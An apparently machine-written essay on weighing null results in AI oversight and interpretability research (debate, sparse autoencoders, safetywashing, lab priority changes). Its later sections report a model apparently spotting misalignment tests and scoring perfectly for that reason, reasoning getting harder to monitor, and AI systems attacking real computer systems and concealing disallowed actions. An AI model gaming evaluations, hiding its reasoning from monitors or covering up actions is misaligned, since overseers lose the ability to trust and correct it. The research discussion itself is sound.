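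Testing several models with the same study design avoids the main weakness of comparing successive studies, which usually change several things at once. A trend across models also needs enough of them. If capability makes no difference, the results will still come out in rising order one time in six with three models, one time in 24 with four, and one time in 120 with five.

A trend can still have a cause other than the one proposed, so the mechanism matters. Using the simple model of critique, researchers can predict the gain from a critic based on its advantage over the judge, which they can measure before running a debate. If the gain appears where they predicted, they have a reason to expect it elsewhere.

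A researcher can set a condition for giving up without requiring proof that the method is impossible. In the numerical example, she might agree to stop once another test is no longer worth the effort. If a working method is worth 20 times the effort of a test, that point comes when the chance of success falls below about 5%. After five null results the chance is 4%, so she should stop unless she has a reason, independent of the failures, to expect success at level 6. Similarly, a sceptic who blames every positive result on a weak baseline should commit to a baseline that would be strong enough.

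### Scores that rise with any improvement

The baseline test is easy to overlook because a method's scores often rise as models improve, even if the method does nothing. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) studied a similar problem in safety benchmarks. Its title refers to presenting improvements in general capability as progress on safety.

They gave 26 chat models a capabilities score based on 12 benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. To calculate it, they put the benchmarks on a common scale and found the weighted combination on which the models differed most. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the models' results. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the rankings agreed using Spearman's correlation, which is 100% if the two orders are identical and averages zero if they are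 unrelated.

MT-Bench, which scores conversations and is meant to match human preferences, had a correlation of 78.7% with capabilities. Chatbot Arena, which Engels and colleagues used as their measure of general ability, had a correlation of 62.1%. The capability benchmarks themselves had an average correlation of 67.5%, so these two measures of alignment with human preferences behaved much like additional capability tests.

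Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety benchmarks report this correlation. For an oversight method, the useful number is the correlation between capability and the method's gain over its baseline. Suppose judges using five successively stronger models have these accuracies:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With debate | 60% | 66% | 72% | 78% | 84% |
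| Without debate | 58% | 65% | 71% | 78% | 85% |
| Gain, in points | +2 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

Accuracy with debate correlates perfectly with capability, but the gain from debate falls as capability rises. A chart of accuracy alone would make debate look like a method that is starting to work. A gain that rose with capability would not be a sign of safetywashing, because someone who blames null results on weak models should predict that rise. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

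### Debate, sparse autoencoders and text explanations

The three methods do quite differently on the five tests:

| Test | Debate | Sparse autoencoders | Text explanations of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level and effect stated beforehand | In part: Khan and colleagues suggested trying the next generation of judges, but named no effect size | No: DeepMind predicted a benefit with the model it tested and found none | No: researchers named better training as the remedy, not a level of capability |
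| Trend within one design | Mixed: stronger debaters helped when the text was hidden, but a stronger judge removed most of the gain on code | Not shown: newer SAE designs gave no significant improvement, and the main studies did not isolate model size | Shown for better training, but not for model size |
| Separately measured mechanism | Promising: the critic's advantage over the judge fits the gains in five pairs of models | Weak: better reconstruction did not reliably mean better classification | Weak: explanations can support good reconstructions and still be false |
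| Baseline with the same model | Sometimes better, mainly with hidden text or a critic more accurate than the judge | Usually no better than linear probes for known concepts | Better in one auditing game without access to the training data |
| Condition for giving up | One, from work with human debaters: a dishonest strategy that reliably wins | In part: DeepMind expected SAEs to be useful for something new already | None in the main studies |

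For debate, the capability-limit explanation has some support but covers only part of the evidence. It is most credible where the critic knows something the judge doesn't. It is much less credible for the tasks without hidden information on which stronger judges did better alone, because further progress may improve the judge as much as the debaters.

There is little evidence that weak language models caused the null results for SAEs. A defender could still blame the SAEs themselves, but would need evidence beyond better reconstruction. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about. It is also disputed whether SAEs do worse than simple baselines at steering, which means changing a model's behaviour through its activations. The benchmark AxBench found that they do, but *Methodological disaster zone*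 mentions a reply entitled *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*.

The null result on activation oracles has the best-tested explanation of the three, because better training improved the oracles without a larger model. The evidence on natural language autoencoders (NLAs), the method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, still lacks a fairer comparison. Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the text, outperformed an NLA for a much smaller Qwen model, but only this baseline used the stronger model. A fairer test would give Opus 4.8 the text in both conditions and add the NLA's explanations in one.

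### DeepMind's decision on sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that DeepMind's interpretability team would give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Their reasoning left little room for the excuse that success would come later. They thought that if SAEs were eventually going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, SAEs should already make something new possible, so they chose a task they could describe without mentioning interpretability.

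They did not treat one failure as decisive, because nobody yet knew which tasks suited SAEs best. They said they might return to SAEs if they saw an important and tractable research direction or significant progress on the method's core problems. They cited Matryoshka SAEs, a newer design that seemed to reduce some known flaws, as an encouraging sign. They admitted that it was "extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues".

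Marks agreed that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already. He objected to the choice of tasks. He also thought the lesson depended on what had beaten the SAE. Losing to another interpretability method made only SAEs look worse, while losing to something simpler, such as searching the training data, made interpretability as a whole look less necessary. People who had hoped SAEs would give a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts had the most reason to change their minds.

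Expecting early signs of usefulness is reasonable for a method that should improve gradually, but not for one with a threshold. In the debate about counting primes, a slightly more skilled debater could go from almost always losing to usually winning, so someone who demanded early signs would have given up just before the method began to work. No comparable theory predicts a sudden improvement for SAEs, so expecting early signs from them was more reasonable than it would be for debate.

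### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

Later in 2025, the DeepMind team extended this approach to the rest of its work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives three reasons for the change. More capable models had made new questions testable, ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks had made disappointing progress, and most existing techniques worked poorly on large models that act as agents and reason at length. The team now starts from a goal that matters for safety and chooses a proxy task, an objective test on current models that should track progress towards that goal.

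In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had scored 0% on tests for misaligned behaviour, apparently because it recognised that they were tests. Researchers compared its activations on prompts about being tested and prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference to make the model less likely to think it was being tested. Nanda said this work had only recently become possible, because earlier models were much worse at noticing tests. Here greater capability created a new problem to study, and a very simple method was enough to make progress on it.

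Nanda also recommends setting a time limit on exploratory work. His team tries to check after two weeks whether an idea has produced something that an objective task can confirm. If it hasn't, they try another approach or move on. This rule allows much less time than Lakatos would. It keeps researchers from fooling themselves for months, but it could also end work that needs longer to show a benefit. Some critics similarly argued that important scientific discoveries often come from curiosity without a clear route to an application.

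*Balancing Rigor and Utility* more specifically criticizes the framework for not explaining how researchers would notice when a proxy task had stopped tracking its goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score is an example. A method can pass or fail a proxy task for reasons unrelated to the goal, so researchers should also check the proxy each time they repeat a test with a stronger model. They can include cases where they already know the answer, such as a model deliberately trained to misbehave, and see whether the task still detects it.

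### A possible mistake about single neurons

After poor results in 2023, many researchers turned from neurons to SAEs and stopped retesting neurons. In the one-layer language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. By the most generous measure in OpenAI's study of GPT-2, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable.

Cammarata, who worked on the OpenAI project and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread much of the evidence. Cammarata retrained the image classifier InceptionV1 with newer architectural features but the same size and training data. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

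Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly interpretable. Small networks used broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, and larger ones divided these into specific cars. This counts against Olah's suggestion that small networks are hard to interpret because they lack room for clear concepts. If Cammarata is right, the network's design and the researchers' tools made interpretation hard, and waiting for larger models of the old design would not have solved the problem.

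The evidence for language models is less clear because both the models and the tools have changed since 2023. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activity separately. The figure depends on what counts as one function and how much weak activity to include, and Cammarata calls the overall argument a working hypothesis. The argument also fits poorly with the experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which people found newer image classifiers no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

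Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide some independent support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output, not only at what activates it. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activated for both a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel, which seem unrelated, but it promoted the word "John" in both cases.

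### Continued work on debate

DeepMind treated its mixed results on debate differently. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues suggested that models might do badly because nobody had trained them to debate. In 2026, the team reported better results from training. This looks more like a progressive research programme than a degenerating one, because the explanation for the earlier result led to a new experiment that could have failed.

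The 2026 experiment tested the explanation only indirectly, because it measured whether debate improved the model in training, while the 2024 experiment measured whether debate helped a judge answer questions. The two also used different problems, and the 2026 researchers had to add word limits to make the training work. Such fixes are normal in a young research programme, but a good fix should also work in settings it wasn't designed for. Tight word limits would look less ad hoc if they also prevented judge hacking in the Qwen experiment by Wells and colleagues.

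### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team was now concentrating on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its new priorities include detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not mention in its writing and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

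Reading a model's outputs and written reasoning is simpler than reading its activations, but it may be getting less reliable as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A method that reads activations could therefore become more valuable without becoming more accurate. If such a method failed to beat a text-reading baseline, the comparison is worth repeating when that baseline gets worse.

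Another reason was that investigators needed to know what Claude and other systems had been "thinking" when, in recent incidents, they attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey also reports that Anthropic runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, although these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

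Anthropic did not completely reject older tools with this change. In June, its *Circuits Updates* (2026) had included new work on SAEs by members of its fellowship programme. Like DeepMind, Anthropic decided where to spend effort, which doesn't settle whether a method can ever work. A team can reasonably stop working on a method with a 30% chance of success if another has a 60% chance, so outsiders who cite the decision as proof that the method failed are reading too much into it.

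### Reporting a null result so that others can retest it

Researchers can make later decisions easier by reporting what they think would have to change. For an experiment with a critic, they would need to give:

- the exact model in each role, the date of testing and a score on a public capability index
- the accuracy of the critic alone, of the judge alone and of the judge with the critic
- how often the judge followed the critic when it was right and when it was wrong
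- the confidence interval, and the smallest benefit that the experiment could rule out
- the suspected obstacle, and a measurement that would show it had gone

Suppose the judge and the critic are each right 60% of the time, the judge follows both good and bad criticism 50% of the time, and an experiment finds no benefit from the critic. With 350 judgments per arm, the 95% interval runs from about seven points worse to seven points better, which rules out a ten-point gain. The simple model predicts a ten-point gain when the critic is right 80% of the time, since 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.10. The researchers could therefore recommend a retest when a critic reaches 80% on the same questions, and say that they will stop blaming the critic's accuracy if a well-powered retest also finds no benefit.

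Anyone with a new model could easily check this condition without human judges. About 700 questions with known answers are enough to measure the critic's accuracy to within three percentage points. If the judge is also a new model, its accuracy without the critic needs measuring again, because the critic's advantage over it may not have changed.

Other methods need different conditions for a retest. A null result for an SAE would be worth retesting if the gap between the SAE and a linear probe on the same model narrowed. A null result for an activation oracle would be worth retesting if a probe found the answer in the activations.

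The researchers should also publish their questions, prompts and code, because few people will rebuild an experiment that found nothing. A retest should begin by repeating the original comparison with only the model changed. If the result is still null, the next step is to improve the prompts or the task, one change at a time. Changing several things at once would make it unclear whether a success was due to the stronger model.
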